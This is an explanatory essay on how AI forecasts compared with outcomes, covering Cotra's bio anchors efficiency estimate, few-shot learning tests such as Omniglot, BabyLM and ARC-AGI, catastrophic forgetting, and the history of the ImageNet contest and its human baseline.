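In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of when transformative AI (AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution) might arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then forecast how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how quickly cheaper chips and larger budgets would make it affordable. Her median date was 2050.

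In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander says the model's main error was its efficiency forecast, which assumed gains of 30% a year when the observed rate was 200%. The 30% figure is a fair summary. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists Cotra's halving times as 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the comparison, or 22% to 41% a year.

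The 200% is less certain. It is Epoch AI's figure of 3 times a year, which is also its rounded version of the 2024 estimate for language models. Much of that evidence predates Cotra's forecast, so it suggests that 30% was already too low for the years before 2020. The newer estimates range from 1.6 to 60 times a year, all above Cotra's 1.3, although the most extreme version of Whitfill's objection would put the rate below 1.3. No one can test the forecast directly yet, because it concerned the computation needed for a system that does not exist, so these comparisons use progress at predicting text as a substitute.

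Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time for images, and on a colleague's summary of an older study of chess, Go and other problems, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress than these sources showed, because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can work on directly, while a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

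That adjustment was reasonable, but it moved the forecast in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3 times a year, and starting with the image figure of 1.7 accounts for the rest. Hernandez and Brown's result for translation, which works out at 3.9 times a year, would have been a much better guide to language models, though it came from a single comparison over three years.

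Alexander gives a different reason for the low starting figure, that matching AlexNet is an easy target and efficiency improves faster at hard ones. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, partly supports this. They measured accuracy by a system's single best guess, on which AlexNet scores about 63%:

| Accuracy to match | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
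| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The halving time is far shorter for the hardest target. But even near AlexNet's level, it is about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so their easy target cannot explain the whole difference. Differences in method and in the choice of networks must also matter.

Replying to a reader who suspected that social pressure had shaped the forecast, Alexander argued that Cotra had little evidence to choose from and that her date would have been too late even if she had adjusted the image figure upwards. Small differences in yearly growth matter a great deal in a model like this. By his figures, she expected the total efficiency-adjusted computation available for training to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times. A trillion-fold gap takes about 22 years to close at the first rate and 12 at the second.

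### How much was spending?

Perhaps AI beat some forecasts only because companies spent more than anyone expected. To check this, the total gain has to be separated into its parts:

$$\text{total gain} = \text{spending} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{efficiency}$$

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives yearly factors of 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which multiply to about 11. Only the factor of 3 measures better training methods.

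Cotra expected large budgets, forecasting a $1 billion training run by 2025, although in 2022 she thought this a little less likely. Alexander judged her forecasts of spending and chip prices to be close to correct. If she expected total growth of 3.6 times a year, with efficiency growing 1.3 times, she expected physical computation to grow about 2.8 times a year. By Alexander's figures it grew 3.6 times a year, partly because companies also trained their models for longer, which she had left out. Efficiency therefore accounts for about three quarters of her error on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives faster growth in physical computation, 5 times a year since 2020, which would reduce efficiency's share to about three fifths.

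The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, training costs had already passed this in 2023. Their forecast for efficiency on ImageNet implied that the computation needed would halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra assumed. When Hadshar put their forecasts for spending, chip prices and efficiency into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, mostly because they expected budgets to grow so slowly. Unexpected spending is therefore a good explanation for the superforecasters' error but not for Cotra's.

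Spending also accounts for much of the improvement in the leading models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training computation at the frontier had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry had raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in how much computation they needed for the same capability, so some had private methods that the 7.5-fold figure doesn't include. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, larger budgets also raised measured efficiency, so the improvement can't be divided exactly between methods and spending.

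Cotra's 30% was a forecast of the gain per unit of computation, so a larger budget does not excuse it, apart from this effect of scale. Most of the forecasts from surveys and contests were about total results. Steinhardt's forecasters had to predict the best MATH score, whatever it cost, and respondents to the 2016 survey had to predict what the best-resourced labs could do, so both groups also had to predict how much companies would spend. If they guessed too low, that helps explain why their forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't make them less wrong. The surprising MATH score also doesn't prove that training methods improved faster than Steinhardt's forecasters expected, because the question did not separate the effect of better methods from the effect of higher spending.

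## Learning from few examples and after training has ended

People who call AI slow at learning usually mean that it needs far more examples than a person does, or that a model doesn't learn from its work after training ends. The first can be true even if training methods need less computation every year.

### Omniglot

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) gives the example of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. Someone who has seen one picture of it can recognise another vehicle of the same kind, point out its parts and imagine new versions. Researchers call this one-shot learning, which means learning a new category or skill from a single example.

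Omniglot, released in 2015, tests one-shot learning with handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each trial has three steps:

1. The solver sees one image of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet.
2. It then sees 20 characters from the same alphabet, in someone's handwriting.
3. It picks the one that matches.

Random guessing gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. Before the test, systems learn about handwriting in general from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, so "one-shot" refers only to the new character.

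People get at most 4.5% of the trials wrong, and they might do better if they took more time. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a program built by the test's designers, gets 3.3% wrong. It treats a character as a short set of instructions for drawing it, stroke by stroke, and looks for the option that the same instructions could have produced.

After three years the designers reviewed what others had achieved. These are some of the error rates that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, collected:

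| Solver | Original test | Practice on only 5 alphabets | Easier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% or less | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Simple neural network, 2015 | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network, 2017 | 13.7% | 30.1% | 4.0% |
| Recursive cortical network, 2017 | 7.3% | – | – |

In the easier version, the 20 options come from different alphabets, so they look less alike, and the system practises on about five times as many characters, most of them made by rotating others. A prototypical network turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the option with the closest list. It appears to match people on this version, but makes at least three times as many mistakes as they do on the original test. Another network got its error rate down to 1.5% with options from a single alphabet, but it also practised on four times the usual number of characters, plus stretched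 and shifted copies.

Omniglot has four other tasks: dividing a character into strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing characters that would suit a given alphabet, and inventing characters freely. Judges trying to tell BPL's new examples from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No new system had attempted all five tasks, and Lake and colleagues concluded that recent approaches were "still far from human-like concept learning".

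"The Omniglot Challenge: A 3-Year Progress Report" compared rival methods with the same researchers' own program, which had built-in knowledge of pen strokes that would not help it recognise an animal. Neural networks had also made progress on the original test, where the best one had cut the error rate almost in half since 2015. But the paper's complaint about how much practice the networks need is fair, because most people learn to read new characters after meeting one or two alphabets, and the networks did much worse when they were trained on only five.

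In 2020 Lake and Reuben Feinman combined neural networks with a stroke-drawing program in one model that could do four tasks from a single image. A new result on Omniglot would be harder to interpret now, because its characters come from real writing systems and a general model trained on much of the web has probably seen many of them.

### The forecast for one-shot labelling

The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast when AI would achieve one-shot learning with ordinary photographs. To meet this milestone, a system that has seen one labelled image of a new kind of object, such as a platypus, must recognise platypuses in nature photographs as well as a typical person could. Levermore lists the median answers as a 10% chance within 4.5 years of the survey, 50% within 8 years (by 2024) and 90% within 20. In February 2023 he judged that labs had not met the milestone.

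The task is probably feasible by December 2026. Someone can show a current multimodal model one photograph of an unusual object and ask which of several other photographs contain it, without any further training. The colour-change experiment by Hochlehnert and colleagues showed that a video model can pick up an unfamiliar visual rule from one example. But neither is the survey's test, since the leading models were trained on thousands of pictures of platypuses. A fair test would use objects that did not exist when the training data was collected, such as unreleased products, and would give people the same photographs for comparison.

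A strict judge could therefore still say the milestone has not been demonstrated, but that would be weak evidence of slow progress. If the researchers' probability rose evenly between 2024 and 2036, they gave the milestone about a 57% chance of being met by now, which leaves about a 43% chance that it would not be.

### What children hear and see

Language models are trained on far more words than any child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts the usual training data at trillions of words. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, so a model trained on one trillion has received about 10,000 times as many.

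In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers must do without this advantage and train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder track. One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim".

On the challenge's own tests, the best first-round entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. So a system can learn a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. Neither a system nor a child can learn medicine or law from that amount of text.

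The rules give models more of an advantage than they seem to. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a model may go through its text ten times, with no limit on computation. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words in total, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track learned by guessing hidden words, with the choice of hidden words varied during training, which is also far from how a child learns to talk. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules, which add a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. The new track should show whether methods tuned on English work in other languages.

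Companies that can get trillions of words have little reason to train on fewer, so the size of their training sets doesn't show how little data the best methods need.

The comparison is less lopsided for images. ImageNet provides about 1,200 labelled photographs of each category, and in a standard test on Atari video games, a system typically gets 900 hours of play at each game. A child may need only one labelled example to learn what a dog is, and a person can learn an Atari game in minutes. But a four-year-old who has been awake twelve hours a day has also had about 17,500 hours of visual experience, nearly all of it unlabelled.

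### Learning from the prompt

Suppose a shop sorts customer messages with codes it made up, K7 for late parcels and K9 for wrong sizes. The shop can teach these codes to a language model in two ways.

The shop can paste a few labelled messages into the prompt, the text the model receives, ahead of each new message. These examples are part of the input, so they affect the network's calculations and therefore its answer, but they don't change the model's weights. Their effect ends with the conversation, so the shop has to paste them in again next time.

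Or it can train the model further on labelled messages, which adjusts the weights. The model can then use the codes in every conversation without being shown examples. But the training takes more data and effort, and it can degrade what the model learned earlier.

Some researchers doubt that the first method is learning at all, because the examples may only indicate which of its existing skills the model should use. That is probably right for tasks like translating into French, but it is less convincing for K7, which meant nothing to the model before it saw the examples. Mitchell defines learning as improvement with experience, without specifying where the program has to store what it learned. Prompt learning should therefore count towards forecasts about learning from few examples, but it should count as continual learning only if the model retains something from the conversation after it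 ends.

### A worked ARC puzzle

François Chollet's ARC tests put this kind of learning under much more strain, because every puzzle has its own rule. Here is a simplified version of a puzzle from Chollet's paper, with R for a red cell, B for a blue one and a dot for an empty one:

```
Example 1:   R . . . B     becomes   . . . R B
Example 2:   . B . . R     becomes   . B R . .
Test:        R R . . . B   becomes   ?
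```

Red moves right in the first example but left in the second, so the rule can't be "red moves right". "Red moves towards blue until they touch" fits both examples and gives `. . . R R B` for the test. "Put one red cell beside the blue one and erase the rest" also fits both examples, but gives `. . . . R B`. People choose the first answer because they see the two red cells as one object and expect objects to stay whole.

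Chollet intended ARC to require only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as ideas about objects, small numbers and symmetry. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, with an average of 3.3 examples each. The solver has at most three attempts to get every cell of the answer right. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private.

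Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. He suggested a program that would search through combinations of simple operations, like "move until contact", for one that reproduced the examples. He also thought that a program that could solve ARC as well as people do would make it possible to program an AI for a wide range of tasks just by demonstrating them. He called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the old hope that chess programs would lead to general intelligence. He gave no dates, so his claims can't be checked as a forecast of when ARC would be solved.

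### Scores and costs

For several years ARC did look out of reach. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of puzzles. These results show how quickly things then changed:

| Test and date | System | Score | Cost |
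|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | About 88% | $4,500 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1, December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | About 90% | $12 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 contest | NVARC | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 contest | Yi-Chia Chen's system | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
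| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, own notes only | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% | $19,000 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, own notes only | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning preserved | 100% | – |

The 2025 contest figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The March and July scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December 2026 results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and that the organisers plan to release a fourth version of ARC-AGI, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

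Any account of what these systems can't do soon goes out of date. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described an analysis of 160 games that explained why two leading models stayed below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra came out less than four months later. ARC Prize found that, under the notes-only rule, it cost less to run at higher reasoning settings because it finished the games in fewer moves.

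Chollet's guess about the method was half right. The successful systems do write programs, but a large neural network proposes them, which is not what he sketched. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry in which several copies of a language model write and test programs that turn one grid into the other, and another stage revises the answers. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, using four graphics chips for twelve hours. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tried something closer to Chollet's sketch, a program search with no neural network. It solved only 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, though at just $0.000035 each.

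### Did they learn from few examples?

Chollet had wanted a test on which nobody could get a good score just by using unlimited training data, but people have partly managed to do so. The 2025 winners trained their systems on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* warned that models may do well because their training data covers the test's subject matter, even if it contains none of the hidden puzzles. A system trained on 300,000 similar puzzles can learn each new rule from three examples, but it learned how to look for rules much more slowly than a person does.

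Systems without that practice score lower. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, and the same network scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers learning from little data the most important problem in AI and thinks it is still unsolved.

Models may also have only a partial grasp of a rule they have found. *PotARCin* tested whether models could use each rule in five further ways, such as stating it, judging whether a new pair of grids obeys it and working backwards from an output. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right output grid for 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles but passed all five other tests on only 58%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 88% and 38%.

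Those drops look worse than they are. A solver that passed each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time, and it would be odd to say that it understood less than half of the rules. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting and are no longer the best. Still, a person who has understood "red moves until it touches blue" can usually state the rule and reverse it, so testing those abilities too is a better test of the concept than the grid alone. The results resemble those on Omniglot, where networks improved quickly at picking the right character and more slowly at the other things people can do with a character.

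In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, called the model's ARC result "great and impressive" but not proof of general intelligence. He expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world, where a computer can't check the answers.

### Why networks forget

A company could in principle make its model learn continually by training it a little more every night on the day's work. But a network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can be shown even in a network with two weights.

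Let the network's output be

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Consider a model that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and both of its weights are 1. Someone then trains it on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is zero, so changing $w_2$ would not reduce the error, and training raises $w_1$ to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it gives 3 + 1 = 4 for the old input instead of 2.

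The network could hold both facts, since weights of 3 and −1 satisfy them. Training didn't find those weights because the old example was no longer there to create an error. A language model has billions of weights and uses the same ones for many skills, so this forgetting happens throughout the network at once.

There are four main remedies:

- Rehearsal mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the small network, training on both examples leads to the weights 3 and −1. The cost is that someone has to keep the old data and keep paying to train on it.
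- A penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Separate weights for each new task leave the old ones alone, but then something has to choose which set to use, and skills learned separately don't improve one another.
- Storage outside the network, such as a file of notes, avoids changing the weights at all.

The best-known penalty method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

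$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_i F_i \,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $F_i$ is how much the old task depended on weight $i$, and λ sets how strongly the penalty protects the old weights. If λ and both values of $F$ are 1 and the error is squared, training gives the small network $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. It then outputs 3 for the old example, where the correct output is 2, and 2 for the new one, where the correct output is 3. Both tasks are left with an error of 1, even though there is a solution that fits both.

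In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions to measure how much it had forgotten. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights. They also tried a model with a large built-in memory, changing only the entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. That model learned as many new facts, and its score fell by 11%. However, a system that lost 11% of its score with every batch of facts would lose more than two thirds of it after ten batches.

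### Is this the main remaining lag?

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix the models' other weaknesses, but thought long-term memory, the only ability on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 had both scored zero, needed a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models. In their view, long prompts give a false impression of memory, because the model still starts each session afresh. A new employee who forgot everything overnight would still be of little use after a month, however quickly they learned each morning.

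The opposing argument is that a model that doesn't learn after training might still do quite well if it keeps good notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the software around GPT-5.6 Sol let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.33% to 95.35% by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them against what it had seen. They also reran the games it did badly on and kept the better score, which helped but could hardly account for such a large gain. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses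 and did no training on the test games.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the software around the model (the "harness"). The notes-only score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the higher score is a fairer measure of learning within a game. A person playing the same game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and it seems strange to deny a machine this memory and then conclude that it learns badly.

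A job can last for years, though, much longer than a game. Notes work well for facts that someone can write down, such as a client's preferred invoice format, but less well for skills that come from practice, such as hearing from a client's tone that a deal is about to fall through. A model also has to reread its notes each time and, as they pile up, find the ones that matter. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore good evidence that stored notes can replace changes to the weights over hours, but little evidence that they can do so over months.

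None of this means progress in continual learning has been slower than expected, because hardly anyone made a checkable forecast about it. Khoja's AGI forecast implies one. He gave a 50% chance that a model will score above 95% overall on the ten equally weighted abilities by the end of 2028. Even a model with perfect scores on the other nine would need more than 50% on continual learning to reach that total, so his forecast implies at least a 50% chance that a model will score above 50% on continual learning by then.

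## Visual recognition on standard tests

Researchers made more predictions about machines that name what is in a photograph, and a yearly contest recorded how fast those machines improved.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, or three if the picture is in colour. A convolutional neural network, the design behind most of the progress of the 2010s, scans this grid with filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the results. Here are one filter and two patches of a picture:

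```
Filter           Patch 1        Patch 2
-1  0  1         2  2  9        5  5  5
-1  0  1         2  2  9        5  5  5
-1  0  1         2  2  9        5  5  5
```

The result is 21 for the first patch, where a dark area meets a bright one, and 0 for the second, which is uniform. A patch that was bright on the left and dark on the right would give a negative number, which the network typically replaces with zero. So this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. The network uses the same filter everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the picture.

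The first layer has dozens of filters, and each produces a new grid showing where its pattern occurs. The next layer scans those grids with its own filters and can detect combinations of edges, such as corners and stripes. Later layers can detect larger parts, such as ears or wheels. Between layers the network often shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so an ear that moves by a few pixels still counts as an ear. The last layer gives every label *k* a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

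$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three labels, with scores of 2 for "teapot", 1 for "vase" and 0 for "dog", the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training determines all the weights, including those in the filters.

Such networks existed in the 1980s, but Yann LeCun, who pioneered them, says in *Helping robots see the big picture* that "we just did not have the computers that we needed". Researchers also didn't have enough labelled pictures. Most turned to other methods, and machine vision improved only gradually until 2012.

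### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet has over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, which its makers took from the nouns in WordNet. ImageNet's yearly contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training. The organisers kept the labels of the test photographs secret. They ranked systems by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. They allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label but might show several objects, such as a desk, a lamp and a mug.

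*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) gives the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the last two. All are for contest winners except the one from February 2015, which Microsoft researchers published between contests.

| Date | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC's team | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox's team | 25.8% |
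| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft's network | 4.94% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet has two reported error rates because its University of Toronto team submitted several entries. Their best entry trained only on the contest's images had an error rate of 16.4%. Another entry, also trained on images from a larger ImageNet release of autumn 2011, got 15.3%. The 16.4% figure is better for comparing AlexNet with its rivals, the best of which got 26.2% that year. Both AlexNet entries averaged the predictions of several networks, which helps to explain why they did better than the single AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown used as their target for measuring efficiency.

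AlexNet was a convolutional network with 60 million weights, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. The vast majority of entries in 2013 were also convolutional networks. The organisers ended this part of the contest after 2017, when there was little room left for improvement.

### How one person set the human baseline

The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had found that the task was extremely hard for anyone without practice, mainly because people didn't think of labels they had never heard of. So they relied on two annotators who practised first. For each photograph, an annotator chose five categories from a scrollable list of all 1,000, each shown with 13 example pictures.

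The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right label in the list.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal test on five friends with no practice, whose median error was 19%. AlexNet therefore beat a typical beginner in 2012, the winner of 2013 roughly matched the less practised annotator, and Microsoft's network passed Karpathy in 2015. The date machines reached "human level" ranges from 2012 to 2015, depending on how long the human had practised.

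Microsoft's lead over Karpathy was also tiny, at 0.16 points. His error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so chance could easily have moved it by a point in either direction. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported Microsoft's 4.94%, which came from combining six networks. The best single network got 5.71% on a different set of images. ResNet's lead of 1.5 points later that year is much harder to attribute to luck. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says ResNet was the first to beat the human figure, which is wrong about the date but defensible if "beat" means by a clear margin.

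The machines and the people also made different mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of Karpathy's errors to closely related categories, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% to not realising that a category was available. GoogLeNet rarely mixed up breeds but often missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, which caused none of Karpathy's errors. It also made errors on photographs with colour filters.

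Jian Sun, who worked on the Microsoft network, said in Eckel's *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* that computers still sometimes confused sheep with cows, which people easily tell apart. But he said computers were better than people at distinguishing breeds of sheep. His team wrote that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. So ImageNet rewarded a kind of expertise that few people have, and computers would probably have overtaken people later than 2015 on a test of everyday objects seen in awkward conditions.

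### Karpathy's ceiling and his photograph

Karpathy had made his own forecast four years earlier, in April 2011, when he tested himself on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as birds, cats and dogs. He was right on about 94% of 400 images, while the best system at the time was right about 80% of the time. He wrote in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) that it would be hard for systems to go much higher, though improvements "up to range of about 85-90%" might be possible.

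By 2015 the best system had reached 95% accuracy, and Karpathy added a note that his prediction was "way off". He had predicted, without giving a deadline, that systems would not pass 90%, and one did within four years. He had suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and said that his estimate depended on this. The training set stayed the same size, so the gain came from better methods and more computation.

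Karpathy's best-known statement about vision, in *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), is less specific. It discusses a photograph of Barack Obama, then the US president, in a locker room. A member of his staff is weighing himself while Obama, behind him, secretly presses a toe on the scale and other people laugh. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, dates the picture to August 2010.

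Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. A scale measures force, so the toe will increase the weight it shows. The man can't see the toe, he will probably be self-conscious about the reading, and the onlookers are laughing because they know he is about to be confused. Karpathy thought the field's tests of labelling and drawing boxes were a very small start compared with this, and concluded that "we are very, very far". He doubted that more data and a few improvements to training would be enough, and thought that computers might need bodies and years of experience of the world.

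He published the essay in October 2012, the same autumn as AlexNet's win. That win does not show he was wrong, because he said explaining a visual joke was far away, not labelling breeds of dog. General models that could explain such a joke arrived about a decade later, but he set no deadline and never said whether he would count ten years as far. He seems to have been wrong about the method. The models that can explain such pictures learned mostly from text and images on the web, without bodies, and improved largely through the kind of scaling he doubted.

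This photograph is no longer a good test, because the web contains Karpathy's explanation of it and many discussions of that explanation. A fair test would use new pictures whose jokes nobody has written down.

Karpathy's CIFAR-10 forecast was too pessimistic, unlike Papert's summer plan of 1966, which was too optimistic about vision. Russakovsky and colleagues were more accurate in September 2014, when they predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best ImageNet systems. Microsoft's network outperformed the practised annotator five months later. By then the trend was easy to see, since the error had almost halved in a year.

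### Did AlexNet break the trend?

AlexNet is often described as a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured how many years of earlier progress the leap was worth. The answer depends on the scale:

| Scale | Yearly progress, 2010 to 2011 | Years AlexNet was ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | About 9% fewer errors | 4 |
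| One divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 6 |

In the first row, AlexNet cut the error by 9.4 points, from 25.8% to 16.4%, which is 3.9 years of progress at 2.4 points a year. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of that rate. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years and concluded that AlexNet wasn't one.

That is a fair answer to AI Impacts' question, but the trend before AlexNet is based on only two contests. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of the curve was "entirely ambiguous". If 2011 had been an unusually slow year, the leap would look smaller.

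AlexNet also sped up later progress. Systems reached 5.1% error in February 2015. If the error had kept falling by the same number of percentage points each year as it did from 2010 to 2011, they would have reached that level in about 2020. If it had kept falling by the same proportion, 9% a year, they would have taken until about 2029. From 2012 to 2017 the winning error halved about every 21 months, whereas at the earlier rate it would have taken nearly eight years to halve. Someone who forecast ImageNet scores in 2011 by extending the contest's past results would have been much too pessimistic.

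### Wrong labels and the last few points

The organisers collected ImageNet's pictures by searching the web for each category's name. They then asked workers a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether it showed a Border terrier. Nobody had to decide which of the 1,000 labels fitted best, so a picture of a terrier on a sofa could be labelled as either, depending on which search had found it. The workers weren't experts, and some confused similar species of bird.

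Russakovsky and colleagues found about five wrong labels among the 1,500 images that Karpathy annotated, or 0.3%. That is too few to explain the fall in error rates from 28.2% to 2.25%, but it is about twice the 0.16-point margin by which Microsoft's network beat the human error rate.

Labels became a bigger problem when researchers began counting only a system's best guess. A system with five guesses can name both the terrier and the sofa in a photo, but with one it has to guess which of them is in the answer key. It may learn to do so from patterns in how the pictures were collected, so a higher score can reflect better guesses about the key instead of better vision.

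Two later studies checked how much this mattered. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabeled the validation images, which most researchers use to compare systems, and allowed several correct labels per image. Recent gains were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones, and the best models predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed by hand the answers still marked wrong for a leading model and found that nearly half were correct.

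These findings mean that some of the late improvement wasn't real, but also that the best systems were closer to perfect than their scores suggested. AI Impacts noted in 2020 that ImageNet scores were still rising, but more slowly than before, as one would expect of a nearly saturated benchmark.

### Six general models on 34 visual tasks

ImageNet tests systems built for one task. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues tested how much of computer vision a general model can do in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026). They gave six general models the same instructions and pictures on 55 benchmarks, grouped into 34 capabilities. The models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8-Max and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-6 Astra had the best score on all but two capabilities.

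For 16 capabilities, the researchers could compare the models with people:

| Capability | Best general model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| Visual mathematics | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Understanding medical images | 86.0 | 45.5 |
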